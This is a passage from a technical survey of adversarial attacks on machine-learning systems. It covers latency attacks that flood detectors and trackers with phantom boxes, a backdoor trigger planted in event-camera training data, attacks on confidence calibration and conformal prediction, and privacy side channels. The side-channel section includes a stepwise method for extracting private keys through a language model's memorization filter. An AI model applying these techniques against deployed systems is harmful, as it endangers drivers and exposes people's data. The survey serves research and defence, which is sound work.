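| Overload | Nvidia A100 | 16 | 54 |
| Overload | Nvidia A10 | 14 | 52 |
| Overload | Nvidia 1080 Ti | 11 | 62 |
| Overload | Nvidia Jetson NX | 23 | 230 |

Groundswell multiplied the possible comparisons by about 36,000 but the total time by only 2.7, because a GPU makes many comparisons at once and the network takes as long as before. The Jetson NX, a small board for robots and cameras, has far less spare capacity. Its average speed fell from 43.5 to 12.3 frames per second even when only a quarter of the pictures came from the attacker.

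A faster GPU doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced the delay on Jetson boards mainly to calculating overlaps. On desktop GPUs, most of the delay came from moving data between the GPU and the CPU, which selects the boxes to discard. On an A100 shared by several users, the strongest attacks still pushed the detector below 30 frames per second.

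The largest delays also damage the output. The strongest version of Phantom Sponges sent 19,200 boxes to NMS and lengthened that step from 2.2 to 37.1 milliseconds, but the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. A milder version preserved 77% of them, but it sent about 9,000 boxes and lengthened the step to only 13 milliseconds. An attacker who wants the delay to go unnoticed therefore has to accept a much smaller one.

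In *Event Burst Trigger*, Baek, Lee and Lee (2026) built a backdoor into a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. They added a trigger to 10% of the training data and labelled those examples with many overlapping boxes around objects that didn't exist. When the trigger later appeared, non-maximum suppression (NMS) took up to 38 times as long. NMS discarded most of the fake boxes because they overlapped, so the final output looked nearly normal, though accuracy fell by up to 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1.

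### How a tracker handles errors

A car rarely acts on the detections in a single frame. A tracker links detections across frames and gives each object an identity. For every new frame, it predicts where each known object should be, often by assuming constant speed, and matches the predictions with the new detections. An unmatched detection starts a new track, which many trackers treat as real only after further matches. The tracker keeps an unmatched track for a while, often 30 frames, in case the object reappears.

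Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the detector in 90% of frames, independently in each frame. The chance that it hides her in all of 30 given frames is $0.9^{30}$, or 4%. With a success rate of 98% per frame, the chance is 55%. The survey by Gu and colleagues cites earlier work in which an attack on the detector alone could need a success rate above 98% to change the tracker's output.

An attacker who understands the matching step needs fewer frames. For example, a parked car might have a box 40 pixels wide. If the attacker shifts the detected box by 10 pixels, then 20, then 30, a simple tracker estimates that the car is moving at 10 pixels per frame and predicts a shift of 40 for the next frame. If the attack stops there, the real box no longer overlaps the predicted one, so the two don't match. The old track keeps moving away from the car, and the tracker has to start a new track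 for the car. Attacks of this kind can hijack or suppress a track without hiding the object for long.

Delay attacks instead increase the number of tracks. With $T$ tracks and $D$ detections, the tracker fills a table of $T \times D$ possible matches and searches for the best combination, which in the worst case takes time proportional to the cube of the larger of $T$ and $D$. Tracks from phantom detections also accumulate across frames. If 100 phantoms appear in new places in every frame and each leaves a track for 30 frames, the tracker eventually holds about 3,000 tracks.

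SlowTrack, an attack on driving systems with NMS, reportedly made tracking 454 times slower and the whole camera pipeline 28 times slower. A later measurement on a Jetson AGX Orin, which the survey also reports, found a smaller but still severe slowdown, with tracking time rising from 3.27 to 139.9 milliseconds as the number of tracks rose from about 20 to 1,678. The standard tracking accuracy score fell from 57 to 1, so anyone monitoring the results would notice the attack.

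### Delays without NMS

Newer detectors such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR don't need NMS because they learn during training to propose one box per object. They evaluate a fixed number of possible boxes, 8,400 for the two YOLO models and 300 for RT-DETR, so extra objects don't slow them down. In September 2026, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, showed that an attacker can still slow the tracker that follows. (Zonghua Gu is the first author of both this study and the survey.)

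TrackFlood maximizes a smooth count of the boxes above the confidence threshold, plus a term for how widely they spread over the picture:

$$\sum_i \sigma\big(50\,(c_i - 0.25)\big) + \lambda \cdot \text{spread}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which is close to 0 well below the threshold and close to 1 well above it. A plain count would have no useful gradient. The spread matters because phantoms in different places become separate tracks. RT-DETR resisted this count, so for that detector the attack pushes each box's confidence past the threshold individually.

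The test used driving videos, a Jetson AGX Orin, and one precomputed perturbation for each detector and strength. A strength of 8 means no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the slowdown for the detector and tracker together, and the share of frames that took longer than 33 milliseconds, the time available at 30 frames per second.

| Detector | Tracker | Slowdown at 8 | Late frames at 8 | Slowdown at 32 | Late frames at 32 |
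|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47 | 0% | 6.90 | 62% |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11 | 0% | 13.54 | 100% |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18 | 0% | 3.10 | 0% |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37 | 0% | 5.09 | 72% |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09 | 0% | 1.90 | 26% |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11 | 0% | 2.19 | 78% |

The detectors' own running times stayed within 1% of normal. The attack had a measurable effect at the fainter setting but caused no late frames with these trackers. The stronger setting did cause late frames, but its change of 32 levels is probably visible. Small differences between the rows mean little, since other perturbations of strength 8 slowed RT-DETR with ByteTrack by factors from 1.05 to 1.22.

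A slowdown factor also doesn't show how much time a system has to spare. BOT-SORT, a tracker that corrects for camera movement, spends most of its time on that correction. At a strength of 8, the attack slowed YOLOv10 with BOT-SORT by a factor of only 1.14, but 12% of frames were late, compared with 7% at strength 4, where the attack was barely effective.

### When a delay causes harm

At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. Under Phantom Sponges, the detector takes 62.2 milliseconds per frame. If it processes every frame in order, it is almost 0.9 seconds behind after one second of video. If it skips frames to keep up, it processes only 16 per second. A car at 50 km/h travels half a metre in the 37.5 milliseconds that Phantom Sponges adds to a frame, and 2.9 metres in the 207 milliseconds that Overload adds on the Jetson NX. Whether the delay causes an accident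 depends on how the rest of the system handles a late result.

EVADE, an independent evaluation that the survey describes, tested four NMS attacks on 15 YOLO models and seven kinds of hardware. The attacks failed when they had been prepared for a different YOLO version or model size. The universal perturbations also failed on a different dataset, even when both datasets showed traffic. Shapira and colleagues had earlier found that a perturbation made for YOLOv5 had no effect on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, although one trained on all three models slowed each of them. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack for several known detectors, but it is unlikely to work on an unknown one.

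EVADE also concluded that an attacker can't exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds when NMS runs on a GPU. It inferred this from timings with synthetic boxes, without measuring every attack on every device. Overload's 230 milliseconds on the Jetson NX falls inside that range, so the conclusion probably depends on the board and the NMS software. The time limit also matters, because a parking camera can tolerate delays that would be dangerous in a fast car.

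Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can alter pixels between the camera and the detector. Someone with that much access could also stop the video, though this would be easier to notice. Physical attacks don't require this access. Groundswell proposes a sticker on the lens or a projected pattern, but tests its attack only digitally. SlowPerception, which projects a pattern into the scene, reportedly caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, and another projector attack, DetStorm, caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. These delays are long enough to matter in traffic, but SlowPerception's reported collision rate of 97% comes from a simulator. EVADE did not include DetStorm because DetStorm's code isn't public.

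### Limiting the number of boxes

The simplest defence is to cap the number of boxes, and its effect depends on where in the pipeline the cap is applied. A cap before NMS limits the work NMS has to do. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 boxes to NMS and YOLOv8 at most 8,000, so the maximum number of comparisons is about 90% lower in YOLOv8. EVADE estimated that, with NMS running on an ordinary processor, attacks could delay YOLOv5 by 2 seconds but YOLOv8 by less than half a second.

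A cap after NMS limits only how many detections the next step receives. In EVADE's tests, lowering this cap from 300 to 10 reduced the final number of boxes under attack to between 6 and 8, but it did not reduce the computation in NMS, which had already finished. The cap does help the tracker, although tracks can still accumulate from one frame to the next. SlowTrack remained effective with a cap of 500 detections per frame.

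In a crowded scene, a cap also discards real objects. Wang and colleagues give crowd counting and traffic monitoring as examples, where a high cap admits phantoms and a low one rejects people or cars. The TrackFlood study measured this cost by placing a cap between the detector and ByteTrack:

| Detector | Cap per frame | Ordinary detections kept | Slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | none | 100% | 1.08 |
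| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| YOLO26 | none | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |

RT-DETR outputs about 23 detections per frame on these videos, so a cap of 10 discards more than half of them to prevent an 8% delay. The cap isn't worthwhile at this attack strength, though it might be against a stronger attack. Some of the discarded detections may have been false, since the study counted boxes without checking them against the real objects.

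An attacker who knows about the cap on boxes can give phantom objects higher confidence scores than real ones. A cap that keeps the most confident boxes then retains the phantoms and discards the pedestrians, so the delay attack also hides people. A time limit on processing has a similar weakness because it makes the system drop frames, which is what the attacker wants.

### Training for the available hardware

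Wang and colleagues train the detector to propose fewer phantoms in the first place. Their method, Underload, starts from the time that a particular device can spare for NMS. If $|C|$ is the number of boxes, the requirement is

$$\alpha\frac{|C|^2}{S} + \beta\frac{|C|}{B} < T - T_{\text{network}}$$

where $S$ is the speed at which the GPU calculates overlaps, $B$ is the speed of data transfer to the main processor, $T$ is the time allowed per frame, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the developer measures. Solving for $|C|$ gives the largest number of boxes the device can handle. If calculating overlaps takes nearly all the time and 10,000 boxes need 20 milliseconds, a device with 5 milliseconds to spare can handle 5,000.

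The detector then trains on pictures with adversarial perturbations, mainly in the background, where phantoms are easiest to create. Training leaves an area around each real object unperturbed. A larger area preserves more accuracy on ordinary pictures but lets more phantoms through, so the device's limit determines how large the area can be.

On a Jetson Orin NX under attack, this training raised the speed from 13 to 43 frames per second. Its effect on accuracy varied between datasets. The table gives the average precision of YOLOv5s in percent, counting a detection as correct if its IoU with the real object is at least 0.5.

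| Dataset | Ordinary pictures, standard training | Ordinary pictures, Underload | Overload attack, standard training | Overload attack, Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (everyday objects) | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| MS COCO (everyday objects) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| BDD (driving) | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that the detector loses only 4.4 points of accuracy on PASCAL VOC. On driving images, where a delay is most dangerous, it loses 16.1 points, nearly a third of its accuracy. The car's detector would be less accurate on every trip, even when nobody attacks it.

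## Confidence scores, output filters and leaked information

Object detectors use a confidence threshold to discard boxes, and many other systems use one to decide when a person should step in. Suppose the bank sends a card to the clerk when its score for "forged" is at least 0.2. An attacker who lowers a forged card's score from 0.3 to 0.15 gets the account without a clerk seeing the card. A test that only counts wrong labels would miss this attack, because the network scores "genuine" higher than "forged" both times.

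### What a confidence score promises

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, developers sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce this error. It divides the network's raw scores $r_i$ by a number $T$, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities:

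$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}$$

With raw scores of 2.2 and 0, the confidence is 0.90 at $T = 1$ and 0.75 at $T = 2$. The label never changes, because the largest raw score stays the largest.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. An attack then lowers every confidence to 0.6 without changing any predicted label. Accuracy is still 90%, but the ECE is now 0.3. If predictions with confidence below 0.8 are sent for review, the attack raises the number reviewed from 0 to 100.

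The company would soon notice the queue. An attacker who knows which predictions are wrong can do more harm by lowering the confidence scores of the 90 correct ones to 0.6 and raising those of the ten wrong ones to 0.99. The threshold then lets through only the ten errors. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because with two classes it never changes which of two predictions has the higher confidence score.

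### Changing the confidence and keeping the label

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four attacks of this kind. Two push all confidences down or up. "Maximum miscalibration" lowers the correct predictions and raises the wrong ones, and the random attack aims for an arbitrary confidence on each picture. The black-box versions adapt a query attack that tries random changes and keeps those that move the score the right way, provided the label stays the same. These are the results for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100:

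| Attack | ResNet-50, ECE | ResNet-50, average confidence | Vision transformer, ECE | Vision transformer, average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

Accuracy stayed at 88.1% for ResNet-50 and 93.5% for the transformer. The underconfidence attack on ResNet-50 needed a median of about 43 queries per image. Raising confidence takes more queries than lowering it. When the transformer's confidence started near 90%, an attacker needed 20 queries on average to lower it by ten points and 884 to raise it by as much.

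The overconfidence attack improved the transformer's calibration because the model had been underconfident. The attack could still raise the confidence scores of individual wrong predictions above a review threshold, which the expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure.

How hard the attacks are to detect depends on the detector, although Obadinma and colleagues call them hard to detect. On CIFAR-100, SpectralDefense separated ordinary adversarial examples from clean pictures perfectly (an AUC of 100, where guessing gives 50), but reached only 70.5 on the underconfidence attack. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell only from 99.8 to 90.2. Grad-CAM maps hardly changed in the examples shown, so the clerk would probably not notice the attack from a heat map.

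They also tested defences against maximum miscalibration:

| Defence | ResNet-50, ECE before | ResNet-50, ECE after | Vision transformer, ECE before | Vision transformer, ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.014 | 0.568 |
| Adversarial training | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.066 | 0.519 |
| AAA (misleading scores) | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.106 | 0.200 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.137 |

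Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling, which moves low confidences into a higher and narrower range. This lowers the ECE because most predictions are right. But it would help little in the example. If it moved the correct predictions from 0.6 to 0.9 and the wrong ones from 0.99 to 0.995, the ECE would fall from 0.46 to 0.19. All 100 cases would then pass the threshold, including the ten errors, which would still have the highest confidence.

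### Errors at the top of the list

A company that reviews its model's low-confidence predictions needs the model to give wrong predictions lower confidence than correct ones. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attack this ranking in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. They measure the error rate among the most confident 10% of predictions, the most confident 20% and so on, and average these rates.

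Their attack, ACE, moves the input one step along the gradient of the model's confidence, lowering the confidence if the prediction is right and raising it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves the step size and tries again. The black-box version takes the gradient from ten other networks and needs only the predicted labels from the target.

On ImageNet, the attack raised the average error rate of the classifier EfficientNet-B0 from 6.9% to 18.5% when no colour value could change by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 30.1% with a limit of 0.05. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 77.67%, so sorting its predictions at random instead of by confidence would give an average error rate of about 22%. With the 0.05 limit, the confidence scores were therefore worse than random ones. With white-box access and a limit of 0.005, nearly all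 of the most confident fifth of predictions were wrong.

Some of the damage came from even smaller changes of 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness level. Rounding would remove these changes when the attacker saved the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file.

Averaging five networks helped a little, but their average error rate still rose from 6.4% to 29.1% when the attacker used networks of other designs. For SelectiveNet, which learns during training when to decline to answer, the white-box attack raised the error rate on accepted pictures from 0.67% to about 8%. Standard adversarial training gave no significant protection.

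ACE needs the correct answers, which Galil and El-Yaniv regard as its main weakness for large-scale attacks. But a forger already knows that his own card is fake, and someone who wants to bankrupt a lender doesn't need the answers, because he can raise the confidence of every "approve".

### Prediction sets and a guarantee that lapses

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, often 90%. The developer takes held-out examples and computes $s = 1 - p_y$ for each, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The threshold $\hat q$ is the value that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new input, the set is

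$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

A system can then act when the set holds one answer and ask a person when it holds several. The guarantee requires new cases to be statistically similar to the held-out ones, and an attacker can break this condition. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) gives the coverage under attack (the probability that the set contains the correct answer) as $F_{\text{adv}}(\hat q)$, the share of attacked cases whose scores stay below the old threshold. This share can fall to zero.

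Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, lowered coverage without changing the question. They calibrated four small open language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then added an invented conversation in which other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%. When the participants disagreed with each other, coverage rose to about 94%.

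An attacker who does not know the correct answers can still target the 10% of questions on which the system is least confident. For the four models combined, coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, a drop that an operator might not notice.

The rule for calling in a person also failed. When the conversation changed the combined answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer for 12.1% of questions, so the system would have acted on it. This figure is based on a median of 64 questions per test split, or about eight failures. For the larger model Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 71.4%. Raising the target coverage to 95% lowered the combined rate to 1.9%, but the system then acted alone on only 2.6% of the questions under pressure, down from 9.2%.

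An attacker may instead want the sets to be too large, so that people have to handle everything. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, do this by maximizing

$$\sum_k \sigma\big((f_k(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta))/T\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $f_k$ is the score of answer $k$ and $y$ is the correct answer. For small $T$, the sum roughly counts the answers that outrank the correct one. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold, because any set that includes the correct answer must also include those. Bao and colleagues report larger sets than with earlier attacks on three image datasets, and smaller ones after training the model on such attacks.

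Attackers can also target the calibration data. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) considers participants in a shared system who submit false scores, either all zeros or all ones. If a fifth of the scores are false zeros, the 90% threshold still covers $(0.9-0.2)/0.8 = 87.5\%$ of honest cases. If a fifth are false scores of 1, the threshold rises to 1 and every set contains every answer. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) requires two separate guarantees, that an attacker can't remove answers from a set and that an attacker can't add any.

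Developers can also calibrate on attacked examples. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives conditions under which this keeps coverage within a chosen tolerance. But developers have to anticipate the attack, and a threshold high enough for strong attacks usually makes the prediction sets larger for all inputs.

### Returning less precise scores

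In many query attacks, the attacker makes a small change to the input and checks whether the score improved. Suppose a change lowers the score for "forged" from 0.874 to 0.871. If the system rounds to one decimal place, the attacker sees 0.9 both times and can't tell that the change helped.

Random noise has a similar effect, but an attacker can average it out. If each answer carries fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a difference of 0.01 at two standard deviations takes about 200 queries for each of the two pictures. Averaging repeated answers doesn't work if the noise is always the same for a given picture.

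AAA, the postprocessing defence in the table above, alters scores so that they lead attackers in the wrong direction. It did not reduce ResNet-50's accuracy, but the transformer's ECE on ordinary pictures was 0.106, compared with 0.014 after temperature scaling. A company can avoid this loss of calibration by using the exact scores internally and altering only those it sends out.

None of this stops attacks that use only labels, such as HopSkipJump or the black-box version of ACE. A label is a score rounded as coarsely as possible, and a useful system has to return at least a label. The bank's customer never sees a score, but if his account opens immediately, he learns that it was below 0.2. He could search for that boundary as HopSkipJump does, although thousands of applications from one person would attract attention.

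### Filters that reveal other people's data

A system's answers can also leak information about the data behind it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the code around a model can leak far more than the model itself, because that code makes the system's behaviour depend on other people's data. Much of the paper concerns membership inference, which means trying to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership in a medical dataset may be enough to reveal that someone has a disease.

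Developers remove repeated training examples (deduplication), partly to protect privacy, because models memorize repeated text and pictures more easily. Some deduplication programs delete every copy instead of keeping one. An attacker who wants to know whether a certain picture is in the dataset can contribute a copy with a wrong label. The program deletes both pictures if the original is there. Otherwise the copy stays and the model learns the wrong label, which the attacker can detect by querying it.

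On CIFAR-10, this attack identified 98% of the pictures that were in the data and wrongly flagged 0.01% of those that weren't. A standard attack without the trick identified 2.7%. When the program keeps one copy of each exact duplicate, the attack's success rate falls from 98% to 40.9%, because the attacker's copy may be the one kept.

Some programs also remove near-duplicates, for example pictures whose unit-vector representations have a similarity of at least $\alpha = 0.9$. The attacker can then build several pictures that each have a similarity of 0.9 to the target but only $\alpha^2 = 0.81$ to each other. The program keeps all of them if the target is absent and at most one if it is present. With eight such pictures, the attack identified 90.4% of members even though the program kept one copy.

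This also undermines differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training so that one example can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about $e^{\varepsilon}$. The calculation assumes that one person's data amount to one example. In the test, removing one picture before deduplication changed 256 examples in the deduplicated data. Training was meant to guarantee $\varepsilon = 3$, a factor of about 20, but the measured value was at least 22, a factor of more than three billion. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because leaving duplicates in the data leaks more in practice.

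**Tokenizers.** The vocabulary of GPT-2's tokenizer includes the names of individual Reddit users. An outsider can reconstruct this vocabulary by placing filler text between a fact and a question about it. If the filler takes up too many tokens, the model can no longer read the fact and answers wrongly, so each query shows whether a string is one token or two. Recovering the entire vocabulary took about 820 million queries, but finding out how GPT-2 splits a particular text took only about 30,000 per megabyte.

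**Memorization filters.** Some systems block any output that repeats a passage from the training data. Everything the system does write is therefore, under an exact filter, absent from the training data. An attacker can use this to recover a secret key one token at a time:

1. Begin with text that is known to precede the secret, such as the standard first line of a key file.
2. Guess the next token.
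3. Send a prompt that repeats the known text and the guess many times and ends with the known text. A language model will almost always continue this pattern with the guess.
4. If the guess appears in the output, it was wrong. If something else appears, the filter has probably blocked the guess, so it was right.
5. Add the token to the known text and continue. After a mistake, no later guess fits, and the attacker goes back.

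Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on three versions of the language model GPT-Neo with a filter they built. They added 1,000 private keys to the filter without training the models on them. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, with around 340,000 queries on average. The smallest and largest models gave nearly the same result, since the keys were in the filter and the model only had to repeat a pattern.

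They also tried the method on a real product, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They asked it to reproduce dated changes to a public program and inferred from what its filter blocked that the training data ended in October 2021. They did not extract anyone's secrets from Copilot.

**Query filters.** Some defences against query attacks remember every input and reject new ones that closely resemble an earlier one. They must check inputs from all users together to stop attackers who use several accounts, so anyone can submit a picture and learn from a rejection that somebody has submitted it before. In a test with 2,000 pictures, this method correctly identified all 1,000 that other users had sent. If the bank used such a filter, anyone with a copy of a card photograph could find out whether the card's owner had applied for an account.

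Outsiders can still learn about the code around current models. For example, the 2026 study of how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 resize pictures reveals the systems' design, but not other users' data. Other researchers have found that explanations also leak information.

### What an explanation adds

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) compare 25 studies in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*. Thirteen concern model extraction (building a copy of a model from its answers), nine concern membership inference, and four concern the reconstruction of private data. One study covers two of these topics and is counted twice.

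Gradients help extraction most directly. For a linear model $f(x) = w^{T}x + b$, the gradient is $w$, so one explanation reveals all the weights. A copy of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label-only queries. On CIFAR-10, an attacker without training images needed 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million to reach 81%.

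Counterfactual explanations help attackers copy a model because they lie close to its decision boundary. One attack used 1,000 queries to copy a model trained on the Adult census data, and the copy matched the original's predictions for about 93% of people.

The evidence on membership inference is more mixed. In one study of EEG recordings, adding counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. In another study, an attack based on the distance to the counterfactual identified 5.13% of members in a credit dataset at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it performed close to chance in several other tests. Even the credit result may be of little practical use if few of the candidates are members. If half are members, about 84% of those flagged are members, but if one in a hundred is, only about 5% are.

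Oksuz and colleagues also warn against attributing all of a new attack's success to explanations. A study that used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter reached AUCs of 91.5 to 93.1, but altering regions chosen without explanations also beat older attacks substantially. A fair test changes only whether the attack uses explanations.

An explanation can reveal the very record it describes, even if that record was never in the training data. For a linear model with a fixed background dataset, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

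$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i = \mu_i + \frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the background average. Suppose each €1,000 of income adds 0.01 to a loan score and the average income is €40,000. A report that gives income a value of −0.15 reveals an income of €25,000. An attacker can learn $w_i$ and $\mu_i$ from explanations of invented applications. More complex models don't allow exact recovery this way, but one study reconstructed features from reports by commercial services of Google, Microsoft and IBM.

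### After the explanation service closes

If a company stops returning explanations, attackers lose an easy source of gradients. They can still estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time and comparing scores. This takes 21 queries for a loan form with 20 features and 150,529 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Withholding explanations therefore protects an image model much better than a loan model, unless the company also rounds the scores.

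Attackers can also generate explanations themselves, either by running LIME, which needs only the model's outputs, or by training a surrogate model and explaining that. Oksuz and colleagues report that attacks using these explanations keep part of their advantage. One membership attack needs only labels and at most 500 queries. It concentrates on records that seem especially vulnerable, so it is precise but misses many members.

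Reports that customers have already received can also leak information. Someone may forward a report, or an intruder may steal it from an archive, and limits on new queries don't prevent either. Companies therefore have to treat old explanations as personal data, with restricted access and a date for deletion. A company can't recall a surrogate model once it has published it.

Altering only one output does not stop information from leaking through the others. MemGuard changes confidence scores to make membership inference less accurate, but attacks that also used explanations still reached AUCs of 87.2 to 88.5. Differentially private training limits what a model reveals about its training records, but it does not limit what a Shapley report reveals about a new applicant.

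Defenses that change the explanations have had uneven results. In one study, small adversarial perturbations of the explanation maps lowered an extraction attack's accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points. In another, clipping, masking and noise reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average. But many such tests use an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense, and someone who can request many noisy explanations of the same record may be able to average out the noise.

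## How deployed systems differ from laboratory settings

Researchers usually assume that an attacker knows the model's weights or at least its scores, can send thousands of queries, and faces a single model that never changes. They also tend to assume that he must hide his changes to the input from people and that he wants a wrong label for its own sake. Each assumption holds for only some deployed systems. For example, an attacker who wants to average out the noise in an explanation has to request it many times, which a bank customer can't do if he uploads one photograph and learns only whether his account opens.

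### Access to weights and scores

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work on AI systems what others could see or change in one of their projects. Companies generally either let people query the model and see its answers or allow neither. All six kinds of attack in the survey, including poisoning and adversarial examples, were relevant in practice. But researchers tend to assume that attackers can make more queries and control more of the training data than companies allow.

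The survey's participants were volunteers recruited through social media, Slack groups and personal contacts. The survey also groups a company's clients with its employees rather than with outsiders, so its results on outside access may understate what a bank's customers can do.

Systems that search network traffic for intrusions are among the least accessible. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) call white-box access to them highly unrealistic, because outsiders cannot see or query such a system. They still assume white-box access in their tests, as a worst case. Across about 2,200 configurations, networks with fewer layers, fewer input features and ReLU activations were generally harder to fool. But all the attacks follow the network's gradients, so part of this advantage could come from gradients that mislead the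 search, as in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. The attacks also change the input features directly, so some altered inputs may not match any traffic an intruder could send, like the impossible sensor readings in the CERN study.

White-box access is realistic for some deployed systems. Google had published the weights of Gmail's file-type model, a supplier who plants a backdoor has trained the model, and a company that misleads its auditors owns the model. An attacker may not even need gradients. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's model, assume that someone without gradients could use much the same strategy by trying random changes to a file and keeping the best.

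### The cost of a query

Research papers usually measure how hard an attack is by the number of queries it needs. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) uses Facebook's spam filter to show why this can be misleading. The filter has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop high-volume attacks, including repeated queries. Little reaches the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The filter also takes time to react and combines the results of several layers, so a spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer caught it or whether machine learning was involved.

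Time can matter more to an attacker than the number of queries. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their expertise in the subject. An attacker with little time might prefer the third-place team's approach.

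Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's working time.

### Phishing pages with blurred logos

The same group looked for adversarial examples made by real attackers. They found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, so they asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognize pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts then had to check by hand.

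The vast majority of these samples were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues took a small subset of the rest, 100 phishing pages, and two researchers tried to infer how each page had confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts. The most common tactics were altering the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Other pages left out the company's name (16) or the logo (13), or stretched the logo (11). The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages used several tactics. None of these tactics requires knowledge of machine learning, although only the attackers could confirm why they used them.

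The sample has a gap because it contains only pages that the detector could not clearly classify. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra et al., 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind works. The detector treats a page as phishing if it closely resembles a known brand's site without being that site, and as harmless if the resemblance is low. Pages in between go to a queue for human operators. A phisher who computed a precise attack could get a low resemblance score, and his page would never enter the queue.

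But phishers may have little reason to go that far. In the system that Draganovic and colleagues describe, pages with mid-range detector scores still reached users, so blurring a logo enough to make the detector uncertain was sufficient.

Blurred logos are also easy to notice. In phishing, a visible change matters only if it makes the victim suspicious, and Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 participants. Half saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with legitimate ones. The other half saw evasive pages, including some of the 100 real ones and some that the researchers had altered to get past their own detector.

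| Phishing page | Participants who recognized it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Evasive, made by real attackers | 63% |
| Evasive, new background image | 50% |
| Evasive, extra images at the bottom | 53% |
| Evasive, password visible while typing | 56% |
| Evasive, typing errors | 85% |

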